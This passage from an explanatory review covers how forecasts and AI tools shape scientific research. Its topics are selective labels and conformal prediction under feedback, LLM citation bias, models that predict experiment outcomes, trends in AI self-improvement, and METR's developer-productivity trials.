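Ajith and colleagues, whose benchmark includes forecasting topic shares, also combined their forecasting models to simulate a year of AI research, starting on 1 October 2024. Each day, the simulation draws a number of new papers and a team size for each one, predicts who will work together, and picks the earlier papers that will influence them. GPT-5 then writes a title and abstract for each paper. The new papers are added to the literature that later teams can build on.

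For each month, Ajith and colleagues sampled 100 simulated papers and used a language model to judge how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours. They did the same for real papers. The simulated papers were less diverse, resembling others from the same month more closely than real papers did. They also became less novel over the year when compared with all earlier papers. Most of this decline disappeared when Ajith and colleagues compared them only with papers from before the simulation, so GPT-5 was repeating what it had recently written rather than going back to old research. The simulated teams and their choices of earlier work were more varied than the real ones, so the lack of diversity probably came from the writing step.

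The simulation doesn't measure what GPT-5 does to a real field. One model wrote every paper, no experiment could fail or produce a surprise, no reviewer rejected a paper for repeating the previous month's, and no student avoided a topic because it looked crowded. A real field in which GPT-5 suggested a tenth of the projects would have all of these checks. The set-up may also have caused some of the repetition, because GPT-5 worked from a few influential papers each time and didn't see most of its own recent output.

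### The order of a list

Even a tool without AI can change what scientists read. The preprint server arXiv sends researchers a daily list of new papers in their field. In the early 2000s, the astrophysics list averaged about thirty papers with full abstracts, so readers had to scroll to get past the second one. Papers appeared roughly in order of submission after a 4 p.m. deadline, and that order applied only to the day's list. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) nevertheless found that, several years later, the median number of citations was 83% higher for papers listed first than for papers further down.

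Much of this came from authors who aimed for the top of the list. Papers submitted within ten minutes of the deadline had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for those submitted after the first half-hour. This gap suggests that authors knew which of their papers were good. But some late papers reached the top by accident, because few people had submitted early that day. Late papers in the first three positions had a median of 12 citations, while papers in positions 10 to 40 had 9. For late papers in first position, the advantage was 44% in astrophysics, and 38% and 71% in two areas of high-energy physics.

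This is close to a natural experiment, with a few weaknesses. Haque and Ginsparg inferred from submission times whether authors were aiming for the top of the list, and only 147 astrophysics papers seemed to reach first position without such intent. Their follow-up, *Last but not Least* (2010), found that high-energy physics papers near the end of the list gained almost as much as those near the beginning, so readers may not simply lose interest as they scroll.

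Other evidence on visibility is mixed. Haque and Ginsparg describe a 1991 study by Phillips and colleagues, which found that journal articles gained citations when a newspaper covered them, but not when it covered them during a strike and the stories never reached readers. In a 2008 trial, Davis and colleagues made randomly chosen journal articles free to read. People downloaded these articles more often but had not cited them more a year later.

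These studies show that an arbitrary choice about presentation can affect which work people cite, but none shows that anyone changed topic. Citations also influence what people read next, and Haque and Ginsparg warned that a scholarly site that recommends popular papers could start a feedback loop of this kind. They preferred personalized lists, which would at least stop one ordering from affecting a whole field at once.

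### Which papers language models cite

Scientists increasingly ask language models for references, and the answers favour work that is already well known. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarizes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models asked for reference lists favoured highly cited and recent papers, prestigious venues and short titles. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models. Among the references that existed, the median citation count was between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, compared with typical medians of 50 to 100 in the same fields.

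That comparison exaggerates the models' bias, because people favour highly cited papers too. A paper with a thousand citations is in a thousand reference lists, so the typical reference is far more highly cited than the typical paper. A fairer test would compare the models' references with those people choose. *Who Gets Cited?* concludes from the work of Algaba and colleagues that models amplify human citation biases, but the gap between models and people is probably much smaller than these medians suggest.

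Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested whether models agree on what to cite when they can't see who is famous. They used 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts but replaced the authors' names with invented ones, shuffled the dates and hid the citation counts. In each trial, a model saw 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten. The twelve papers that each model cited most took between 23% and 30% of its citations, compared with about 16% under random choice. Eleven models from three companies largely agreed on the favourites, so using a mixture of models would still leave more than half of the concentration above the random level.

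When eight experts did part of the same task, their combined choices looked almost random. This doesn't show that the models have worse judgement, because careless choices would look the same. One person also did 41 of the experts' 53 trials. Since the titles were real, the models may have recognized some papers from their training data. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models' shared preference comes from citation habits they absorbed or from similar criteria for which papers look citable.

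Without the limit of ten citations, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference for particular papers. So a scientist who asks for five key references would probably get a narrower view of a field than one who asks for everything relevant. The experiment covered only one topic and didn't examine what authors do with the references they get.

### Language models as writing assistants

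Randomized evidence on this subject is rare, but Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*. In 2024 they generated feedback with a language model for a random half of 31,020 new preprints and emailed it to the authors, while the other authors received none. Within a month, the authors who got feedback had posted about 4.5 revisions per hundred papers, compared with about 4 in the control group.

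The feedback also affected later writing. Among authors who had shown little sign of using language models before, a detection program estimated that models wrote 15.0% of the text in abstracts posted over the following year, compared with 14.2% in the control group. The control figure suggests how quickly language-model writing spread without encouragement. Detectors are unreliable, but their errors should affect both groups about equally, so the difference is more trustworthy than either figure. The experiment had no placebo email, so part of the effect may come from hearing from anyone about a new paper.

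In the experiment, the feedback affected revisions and later use of language models, most clearly among authors outside English-speaking countries and those early in their careers. The experiment did not measure whether the feedback changed anyone's topic or increased their output. The 9.61% figure from Hao and colleagues doesn't show this either, because it concerns AI as a research method. But greater output could change the mix of topics in a field even if everyone kept the same interests. If a field had two equally large topics and writing assistants let researchers in one of them publish 20% more papers, that topic's share would rise from 50% to about 55%.

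### Benchmarks that steer AI assistants

Scientists also influence which AI tools they will have. AI developers use public benchmarks to find out where their models are weak, and scientists write many of the problems in those benchmarks. Spelda and Stritecky (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, describe these problems as performative feedback. For example, chemists might publish a set of hard reaction problems. Developers then work to raise their models' scores on it, the models become better at chemistry, and chemists get more help than scientists in fields without such a benchmark. If the extra help attracts more work to those problems, the benchmark has changed the direction of science.

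Spelda and Stritecky conclude that before accepting a problem into an influential benchmark, reviewers should consider where it will steer the models as well as whether it is valid, meaning that it tests what it claims to test. To keep benchmarks diverse, they recommend choosing new ones on which a model's score is hard to predict from existing evaluations. For example, a proposed chemistry test whose scores closely follow those on existing mathematics tests would push developers in a direction they are already going. Badly written questions can also produce unpredictable scores, so validity still matters.

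This is a philosophical argument, not a measurement. It is strongest if training a model for one field helps little in others. If better reasoning about chemistry also improves a model's reasoning about ecology, benchmarks will steer science less. Someone could test this by comparing how quickly models improve in fields with and without a new benchmark, then checking whether papers shift toward the fields where models improve faster. The comparison would be difficult because scientists tend to write benchmarks for fields where interest in AI is already growing.

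### What this would do to a forecaster trained on earlier papers

These studies measured tools and papers rather than forecast errors, so their implications for the topic-share table are inferences. If AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data, a model trained on papers from before its spread would forecast too little growth for those topics. Retraining would reduce the error, but the forecasts would stay too low while adoption kept accelerating. If the same topics would have grown anyway, there would be nothing to correct. AlphaFold2 could cause the opposite error. A model trained when scientists preferred proteins with known structures would keep predicting that preference after the tool had weakened it. Both errors could occur even if nobody read the forecasts.

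A citation forecast could be partly self-fulfilling if a site used it to decide which papers to list first. Suppose two equally good papers got slightly different predictions by chance, and the site listed the one with the higher prediction near the top. If list position had as large an effect as it does in astrophysics, that paper might end up with 12 citations and the other with 9. The forecast would then appear to have been right about which paper was better. The next version of the forecasting model would be trained on those citation counts, and might give more weight to whatever had separated the two predictions.

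Language models that recommend popular papers would probably make citations easier to predict, because anyone can see in advance which papers are popular. A forecaster could then become more accurate without getting better at recognizing good work. Topic forecasts that use citations as a sign of interest could overestimate that interest, because a topic could gain citations from chatbots repeatedly recommending its best-known papers, even if few people were planning to work on it.

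Writing assistants would affect forecasts of paper counts more than forecasts of each topic's share of papers, since an equal percentage increase in every topic leaves the shares unchanged. But if assistants tend to add the same fashionable terms to abstracts, a tool that identifies topics from keywords would record growth in those topics even if no more scientists were studying them.

The effect of benchmarks would be harder to learn from old papers, because few benchmarks have clearly changed a field. But benchmark release dates are public, so the operators could start recording them now, along with each topic's growth before the release, and later check whether their forecasts were too low for topics that gained a benchmark.

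## Forecasts that decide which experiments are run

When a laboratory tests only the compounds its forecasting tool ranks highest, it doesn't find out whether the tool ranked any good compounds too low. This is an example of selective labels, a problem that Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) formalized for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the problem to a 1983 medical statistics paper by Begg and Greenes on "verification bias", which can distort estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy when doctors choose which patients also get the definitive test.

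### The successes a tool misses

Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 candidate materials, and a laboratory makes and measures the top 100. Forty of them succeed, so the tool's *precision*, the share of its selections that succeed, is 40%. These results don't show the tool's *recall*, the share of all the successful candidates that it selected. Recall could be anywhere from about 4%, if all of the other 900 would have succeeded, to 100%, if none would have.

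Suppose the laboratory also tests 50 of the other 900, drawn at random, and gets five successes. That 10% success rate implies about 90 successes among the 900 and a total of about 130, so the tool's recall would be 40/130, or about 31%. The tool's picks succeed about three times as often as random picks, which would succeed 13% of the time, but it still misses more than two-thirds of the successes.

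Fifty tests give only a rough estimate of recall. With five successes in 50 tests, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate among rejected materials is 3.3% to 21.8%. That means between 30 and 196 missed successes, and a recall between 17% and 57%. If the laboratory tested 200 of the rejected materials and found 20 successes, the interval for recall would narrow to about 23% to 42%, but this would take twice as many tests as the laboratory ran on the materials the tool selected.

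Another way to get the figure of 130 is to weight each tested material by one divided by its chance of being tested. The top 100 were certain to be tested, so each of their 40 successes counts once. The others had a chance of 50 in 900, so each of their five successes counts 18 times, and 40 + 5 × 18 = 130. This works only if every candidate had some chance of being tested. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this condition rarely holds under selective labels, because cases that experts find easy to reject never enter the data. If a laboratory tests only the top 100, the other 900 materials have no chance of being tested, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

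The draw also has to be random. If an experienced chemist picks the 50 using her own judgment, she may well find more than five successes, because she notices things that the database doesn't record. Multiplying her successes by 18 would then overestimate how many the tool missed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers this case, in which a decision-maker has information that the algorithm lacks, and derives ranges for the algorithm's performance instead of single values.

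Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution for cases where several people make the decisions, which relies on some being more lenient than others. Suppose one programme officer funds 40% of proposals and another funds 10% of a similar set. Researchers can have a tool pick the most promising quarter of the projects the lenient officer funded, then compare how those projects turned out with the strict officer's record. Neither officer's results provide evidence about proposals that both would reject.

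### Searches that get narrower

If a tool ranks a candidate too high, the laboratory tests it and the next version of the tool learns from the failure. But an error in the other direction can last indefinitely, because the laboratory may never test a candidate that is ranked too low. Suppose a laboratory is choosing between two families of compounds, and nobody knows yet that family A succeeds 20% of the time and family B 30%. In a first trial of ten compounds from each, A has two successes and B has only one. B would have one success or none about 15% of the time. The tool now estimates 20% for A and 10% for B, and the laboratory spends its next 100 tests on A.

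About 20 of those tests succeed, as the tool forecast. Retraining barely changes either estimate, so the next 100 tests also go to A. The tool is performatively stable and looks well calibrated on every new result, yet the laboratory gets about ten fewer successes per hundred tests than it could.

Dost, Pullar-Strecker and colleagues (2023), in *Combatting over-specialization bias in growing chemical databases*, describe a similar spiral. Models predict reliably only for compounds like those already in the data, so chemists run more experiments on similar compounds, and the retrained model becomes even more specialized in them. They looked for this in two databases of how chemicals break down in the environment, with 343 and 248 starting compounds. Each database had one large and one small cluster of compounds. Chemists kept adding compounds between 2000 and 2015, but the gap between the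 clusters never closed. In the early years, the average compound also moved closer to the centre of the data.

This is only weak evidence of harm from forecasting tools. The databases are small, human habits could have produced the same pattern without any model, and a pesticide database should contain mostly pesticides. Dost and colleagues agree that some specialization is useful, and they cite earlier work finding that chemists tend to choose compounds based on their own and their colleagues' past successes.

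Their remedy, a program called CANCELS, fits a smooth bell-shaped curve to the compounds in a database, finds where the data fall short of the curve, and proposes compounds from a larger pool to fill the gaps. They tried it on Tox21, a set of 11,093 compounds with known toxicity results. In each of 100 runs, they trained a model on 2,219 compounds and used CANCELS to choose additions from a pool of 4,437. These additions improved predictions more than the same number of compounds from crowded regions did, especially for compounds in sparse regions.

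Adding the compounds CANCELS selected also improved predictions more than adding the whole pool. This is surprising because the test compounds came from the same source as the pool, and more data from that source would usually help. The finding needs to be repeated on other datasets. CANCELS is also designed to stay within a database's existing domain, so unlike a random sample of rejected candidates, it can't estimate how many successes lie outside that domain.

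### Margins of error for compounds chosen at random

A laboratory could protect itself against bad forecasts if each one came with a reliable margin of error. *Conformal prediction* provides such margins for any model, however poor. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Train the model on some of the data, and set aside 99 compounds that the laboratory has already measured.
2. Use the model to predict each of the 99, and record the size of each error.
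3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest.
4. For a new compound, give the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

If the new compound comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank when all 100 errors are ordered by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 errors, so the interval contains the true value 90% of the time. Statisticians call this percentage the interval's *coverage*. A bad model gets wide intervals, but they have the same coverage. The 90% is an average over all compounds, and coverage may be lower for some types than for others.

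Coverage can fall sharply when a laboratory uses the model's predictions to choose which compounds to test. Suppose 1,000 compounds all have a true value of 1.0. The model's predictions are within 0.1 of that value for 950 of them and 0.5 too high for the other 50. A margin of 0.1 covers 95% of compounds drawn at random. But if the laboratory tests the 50 compounds with the highest predictions, it gets the 50 whose predictions are 0.5 too high, and the margin covers none of them.

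### Correcting for the model's own choices

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, describe *feedback covariate shift*, in which the training data influence which inputs the tool proposes next but the relationship between an input and its outcome stays the same. Assuming a fixed relationship is reasonable for a protein's brightness, but the assumption fails for a topic's share of papers and for a project whose chance of success rises because a funder liked the forecast.

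Their correction gives more weight to measured proteins that resemble the ones the tool likes to propose. Let p(x) be the probability of drawing protein x when the training data were collected, and let q(x; D) be the probability that the tool proposes x after training on dataset D. The weights come from the ratio

v(x; D) = q(x; D) / p(x).

To decide whether a value y belongs in the interval for a newly proposed protein, the method goes through these steps:

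1. Pretend that the new protein has the value y, and add it to the n measured proteins.
2. For each of the n + 1 proteins, train the model on the other n and record its error on the one left out.
3. Weight each protein's error in proportion to v(x; D), where x is that protein and D is the other n. Scale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Keep y if the new protein's error is no larger than the weighted 90th percentile of all n + 1 errors.

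The interval consists of every y that passes. Fannjiang and colleagues prove that it contains the true value at least 90% of the time, for any model and any amount of data. Without feedback, every weight is 1/(n + 1), and the method becomes ordinary conformal prediction.

With plenty of data, a laboratory can set aside some measured proteins, as in the simpler method, and weight each one by q(x)/p(x), using the same fixed q and p for all of them. Suppose it sets aside 100 proteins, 90 from a common family and 10 from a rare one, matching how often each family occurs. If the tool draws half its proposals from each family, a common protein gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a rare one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each rare protein counts nine times as much as a common one, so the model's errors on rare proteins strongly affect the width of the interval.

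If the rare family made up only 1% of the data, a new rare protein would carry a third of the total weight. Its error is unknown, so the method has to allow for an infinite one, and it returns an infinite interval whenever that error carries more than 10% of the weight. The same usually happens if the tool always proposes its top-ranked protein, because most of the measured proteins would have had no chance of being proposed and so get zero weight. The correction is therefore useful only if the tool's choices are partly random, with known probabilities.

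Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein that earlier researchers had all measured. They trained a model on 96, 192 or 384 of them and used its predictions to sample new ones with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). At λ = 0 every variant is equally likely, and a larger λ favours high predictions more strongly. Over 2,000 trials per setting, coverage for blue brightness stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%, so the intervals were hardly wider than necessary.

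At λ = 6, with 96 or 192 training proteins, many intervals were still too wide to use because they spanned the whole range of brightness in the data. For red brightness, raising λ beyond 2 made an interval less likely to lie entirely above the brightness of an existing parent protein. The model's average prediction kept rising with λ, so someone who looked only at the predictions would have kept raising it.

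A second test used a neural network and more than 8.5 million measured variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy. Coverage was again close to 90%. At the highest setting, λ = 7, more than 17% of the proposed variants had an infinite interval. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest stopping at a λ of 4 or 5.

### Many rounds of selection

Laboratories usually select, test and retrain many times, and the one-round correction can fail after the first round. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended it to later rounds. The weight of a data point i becomes

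wᵢ ∝ Σ (over orderings with i last) Π (over positions j) q(xⱼ | the data before position j).

For each order of the data that puts point i last, the product gives the probability that the initial sampling and the tool would have picked the inputs in that order. The probabilities of the outcomes drop out of the formula because each outcome depends only on its input, whatever the order.

The number of orderings quickly becomes unmanageable. With 32 initial data points and ten rounds, the exact formula has about 5 × 10¹⁵ terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore count only the most recent rounds, and counting three reduces the number of terms to 68,880.

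In their simulations on the fluorescent proteins, this approximation kept coverage at or above the target through ten rounds of design with a neural network, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round correction both fell below it. It also kept coverage at or above the target over 70 rounds of *active learning*, in which new measurements are made where the model is most uncertain. The intervals were again occasionally infinite, which Prinster and colleagues could avoid by limiting how far the selected points could be from the original data.

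To choose that limit, Fannjiang and colleagues recommend comparing the intervals at different values of λ and picking an acceptable value. But Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that using the intervals to choose a selection rule voids their coverage guarantee. This is because the choice favours rules whose risk the data happen to understate, much as picking the compounds with the highest predictions favours those whose predictions are too high.

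A 2026 method starts from an old selection rule with an acceptable record and a new, more ambitious one. It lets the new rule propose each candidate only up to a set multiple of how often the old rule did. The method raises this cap as long as the estimated risk, plus a safety margin, stays within a tolerance that the user sets, such as 10% of proposed proteins being impossible to make. This guarantees that the average rate of such failures stays within the tolerance, without requiring a correct model of what causes them. In protein experiments, a moderate cap sometimes produced better designs than no cap, because fewer tests were wasted on proteins that couldn't work. The guarantee assumes that candidates keep responding to tests as before, and it doesn't account for good candidates that the cautious rule never proposes.

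### Language models that predict experimental results

Language models have brought the same kind of selection to AI research, where a single experiment can use thousands of hours of computing time. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Standard models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even when a program retrieved relevant papers for them. Both models date from early 2025, so this is weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also built their own system and tested it on unpublished projects, whose results couldn't have been in its training data.

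Later work suggests that training on experimental records matters more than the choice of model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on comparisons between ideas matched or outperformed frontier models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records from nine kinds of AI experiment, which had taken over 171,000 hours on H100 chips. Giving models knowledge from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. Across 13 language models, adding this knowledge could improve the rankings more than switching models or letting them reason for longer.

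The same project let the models choose which experiments to run over several rounds with a fixed budget. Knowledge from the same kind of experiment raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other kinds raised it by 11.6%. This is a fairer test of usefulness than accuracy alone, because researchers care about what they find. But the best result doesn't show how many better experiments the models passed over.

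Selecting projects this way would soon leave a laboratory unable to check whether the predictions work. Suppose it has 200 pairs of ideas and runs only the idea that the model prefers in each pair. It can't score any of the 200 predictions, because it doesn't know how the rejected ideas would have done. To measure the model's accuracy, it has to run both ideas in some randomly chosen pairs. If it does this for 20 pairs and the model is right in 13, the estimated accuracy is 65%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 85%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. With 100 pairs and 65 correct, the interval is 55% to 74%, but the laboratory has to run 300 experiments instead of 200.

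The records used for training already have gaps of this kind. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success* took its outcomes from public leaderboards, which list methods that somebody thought worth finishing and submitting. If researchers stop running experiments that a model expects to fail, later records will contain fewer failures and, more importantly, fewer surprising successes. The paper also suggests using its models to reward AI agents for promising ideas. An agent trained like that would learn to propose whatever the predictor rates highly, including ideas it overrates, so its proposals would need more random checks than ideas from people who had never seen the predictor's ratings. (Human forecasters whose advice selects projects raise a similar problem, which depends on how they are paid.)

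### What random tests cost

In the example of 1,000 materials, the laboratory could have spent its 50 random tests on the materials ranked just below the top 100. If a quarter of those had succeeded, it would have found 12 or 13 successes instead of five, so testing at random would have meant seven or eight fewer successes.

Whether the 50 random tests are worthwhile depends on what the laboratory can do with the answer. If one success is worth the cost of 50 tests, any group of materials with a success rate above 2% is worth testing. The whole interval for the rejected materials, 3.3% to 21.8%, is above that, so the laboratory should keep testing down the list. Results from the top 100 alone would not have given it a good reason to do so. If a success is worth only ten tests, the break-even rate is 10%, which falls inside the interval, so 50 random tests can't show whether the rejected materials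 are worth testing.

Exploration looks much more worthwhile when searches are repeated. Suppose the laboratory with two families of compounds had reserved ten of every 100 tests for family B. After three rounds, it would typically have seen ten successes in 40 tests of B, counting the unlucky first trial. That is a 25% success rate, above A's 20%, and switching to B would bring about ten extra successes in every later round. If B's true rate had been only 10%, the laboratory would have lost about one success a round by reserving those tests.

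A laboratory can also make its tests of rejected candidates more productive by testing some more often than others, as long as it records each candidate's probability of being tested. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*, a review of methods that combine many predictions with a few measurements, describes ways to target measurements where they are most informative. Suppose 200 of the 900 rejected materials narrowly missed the cutoff and 30% of them would succeed, compared with about 4% of the other 700. Testing 20 at random from the first group and 30 from the second would find about seven successes on average, compared with five if all 50 were drawn at random from the 900. It would also reduce the standard error of the estimated number of missed successes from about 38 to 33. This gain in precision is modest, but the extra successes make the tests easier to justify.

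*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies how few tests are enough when a forecaster must either trust each prediction or test it, and never learns how the trusted predictions turned out. Its method tests a fraction T^(−1/3) of T candidates, which is 100 of 1,000 (10%) or 10,000 of a million (1%). The possible shortfall in average coverage from its target shrinks at the same rate, so the guarantee is much more useful for a large automated screen than for a laboratory with a few hundred candidates.

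Random tests are least informative when successes are very rare. If the laboratory had found no successes in its 50 tests, it still couldn't have ruled out about 60 missed successes among the 900. Random tests are also hard to justify when each one is a five-year project. A funder that backs ten projects a year is unlikely to give half its budget to randomly chosen rejected proposals, but it could hold a lottery among proposals close to the cutoff and combine the results over several years. That would show whether the ranking was accurate near the cutoff, but would leave the lowest-ranked proposals untested. The funder would have to randomize who sees the published ranking to find out how it affects what researchers propose.

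## Forecasting AI progress when AI does part of the research

AI progress is a less stable target for forecasters than a protein's brightness, which is the same whether or not a model predicted it. AI companies use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, so better models may bring still better ones sooner, even if nobody publishes a forecast. Published forecasts can also affect progress by attracting money to AI or prompting calls to slow it down.

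### From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose AI makes a share f of the work in a research project k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − f) + f/k years, so the speed-up is

1/((1 − f) + f/k).

If half the work in a one-year project runs ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 years, a speed-up of about 1.8. Making that half instantaneous would only raise the speed-up to 2. If AI instead made 80% of the work ten times faster, the speed-up would be about 3.6. Once AI is fast at some tasks, which tasks it takes on next matters more than how much faster it gets at the old ones.

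Engineers call this Amdahl's law. For example, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but researchers who can produce code quickly may write more of it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to work out what this implies for research. If every result needed fixed amounts of code and other work, and the other work used to take half of researchers' time, then even instant coding could at most double their results and their code. An eightfold rise in code would therefore mean that they were writing more code per result.

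If each line of code is as good and as concise as before, as Kwa assumes, every economic model he tried implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him. One comment on the LessWrong version of Kwa's post describes a workplace that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as it used to. If research is like that, the amount of code will grow much faster than results.

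Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to algorithms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them free, training still costs half as much as before. They therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve account for most of the cost.

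### What a trend can and cannot show

Many forecasts of AI progress extend a trend, often the one in METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes four months. If every later doubling takes just as long, n doublings take 4n months. If AI speeds up the research so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 40(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. If research gets harder and each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, they take 40(1.1ⁿ − 1) months.

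| Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 months | 7.6 months | 8.4 months |
| 5 | 20 months | 16.4 months | 24.4 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 26.1 months | 63.7 months |

After two doublings, the accelerating trend is only twelve days ahead of the steady one, and the horizon is about 7% longer than under the steady trend. A few new tasks in the test, or a model released two weeks late, could hide a difference that small. After five doublings, the gap is 3.6 months and the horizon is almost twice as long. If the acceleration continued, the horizon would double infinitely many times within 40 months. That can't happen, so the pattern has to end at some point, but the first year's data aren't enough to predict when.

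A slowdown is just as hard to see early on. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described three possible futures: the trend stalls, efficiency gains continue while people still control the direction, or AI fully takes over its own improvement. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. However, based on the figures in the table, flattening could have begun two doublings ago without anyone noticing.

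A past trend in AI progress already includes whatever AI contributed to the research. Extending the trend assumes that the feedback from AI to AI research will stay equally strong relative to the other influences on progress, such as growth in staff and computing power and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If that balance changes, the forecast is wrong, even if the trend fits the old data perfectly.

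AI progress can speed up for reasons other than feedback from AI-assisted research. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months) and have grown about tenfold a year since (doubling every 3.6 months). It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizable part of companies' spending on computing. On that account, much of the acceleration comes from a one-time shift in spending.

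Total growth can also accelerate when each part grows at a steady rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If a company with 90% of the revenue grows 3.5-fold and one with 10% grows tenfold, the total grows about 4.2-fold. Once each has half the revenue, the total grows about 6.8-fold, although neither company's growth has sped up.

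*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast without self-amplifying feedback. Forecasters therefore need to measure the feedback directly, starting with how much AI speeds up the people who use it.

### METR's trials

The best-known measurement is a randomized trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers, whom METR paid $150 an hour, completed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed each task before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude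 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. Thirty-four economists predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. But tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut the time per task by 20%.

The developers could tell which tasks were long, as their forecasts of task times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: over-optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their own code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and the AI's lack of knowledge about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

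The developers' over-optimism made their forecasts slightly performative. They could ignore the AI tools whenever they expected no benefit. Because they expected AI to help, they probably used it on some tasks where it slowed them down, which made their forecasts partly self-defeating. The economists' forecasts were also wrong, but they did not affect anyone's work in this way.

The result applies to experienced developers working on mature projects with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to unfamiliar code, small new projects or later models. In August 2025, METR began a second trial to see whether the result had changed. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

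In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had changed the time per task by −18% for the original developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

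Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take ten hours without AI. AI saves 4% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. If he submits only the first seven to the trial, the measured saving would be 4%, but the saving across all ten would be about 30%. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

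METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates, but notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing from the study. It had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some people from taking part. Other participants worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

The second trial is another case of selective labels. Developers' forecasts of how much AI would help determined which tasks METR could observe, and the tasks on which they expected AI to help most were missing. This problem gets worse as AI improves, so forecasters may never get a clean comparison with unaided work.

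METR's latest design gives everyone an AI model and the same task, so nobody has to give up AI or can choose an easier task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training a language model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot covers a single task with an obvious score, and it measures the advantage of one model over another rather than the total effect of AI.

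Surveys are cheaper than trials but much harder to trust. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 estimate covers roughly the period in which METR's trial found a slowdown, although the trial involved different people and measured time instead of value.

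### What AI companies measure about themselves

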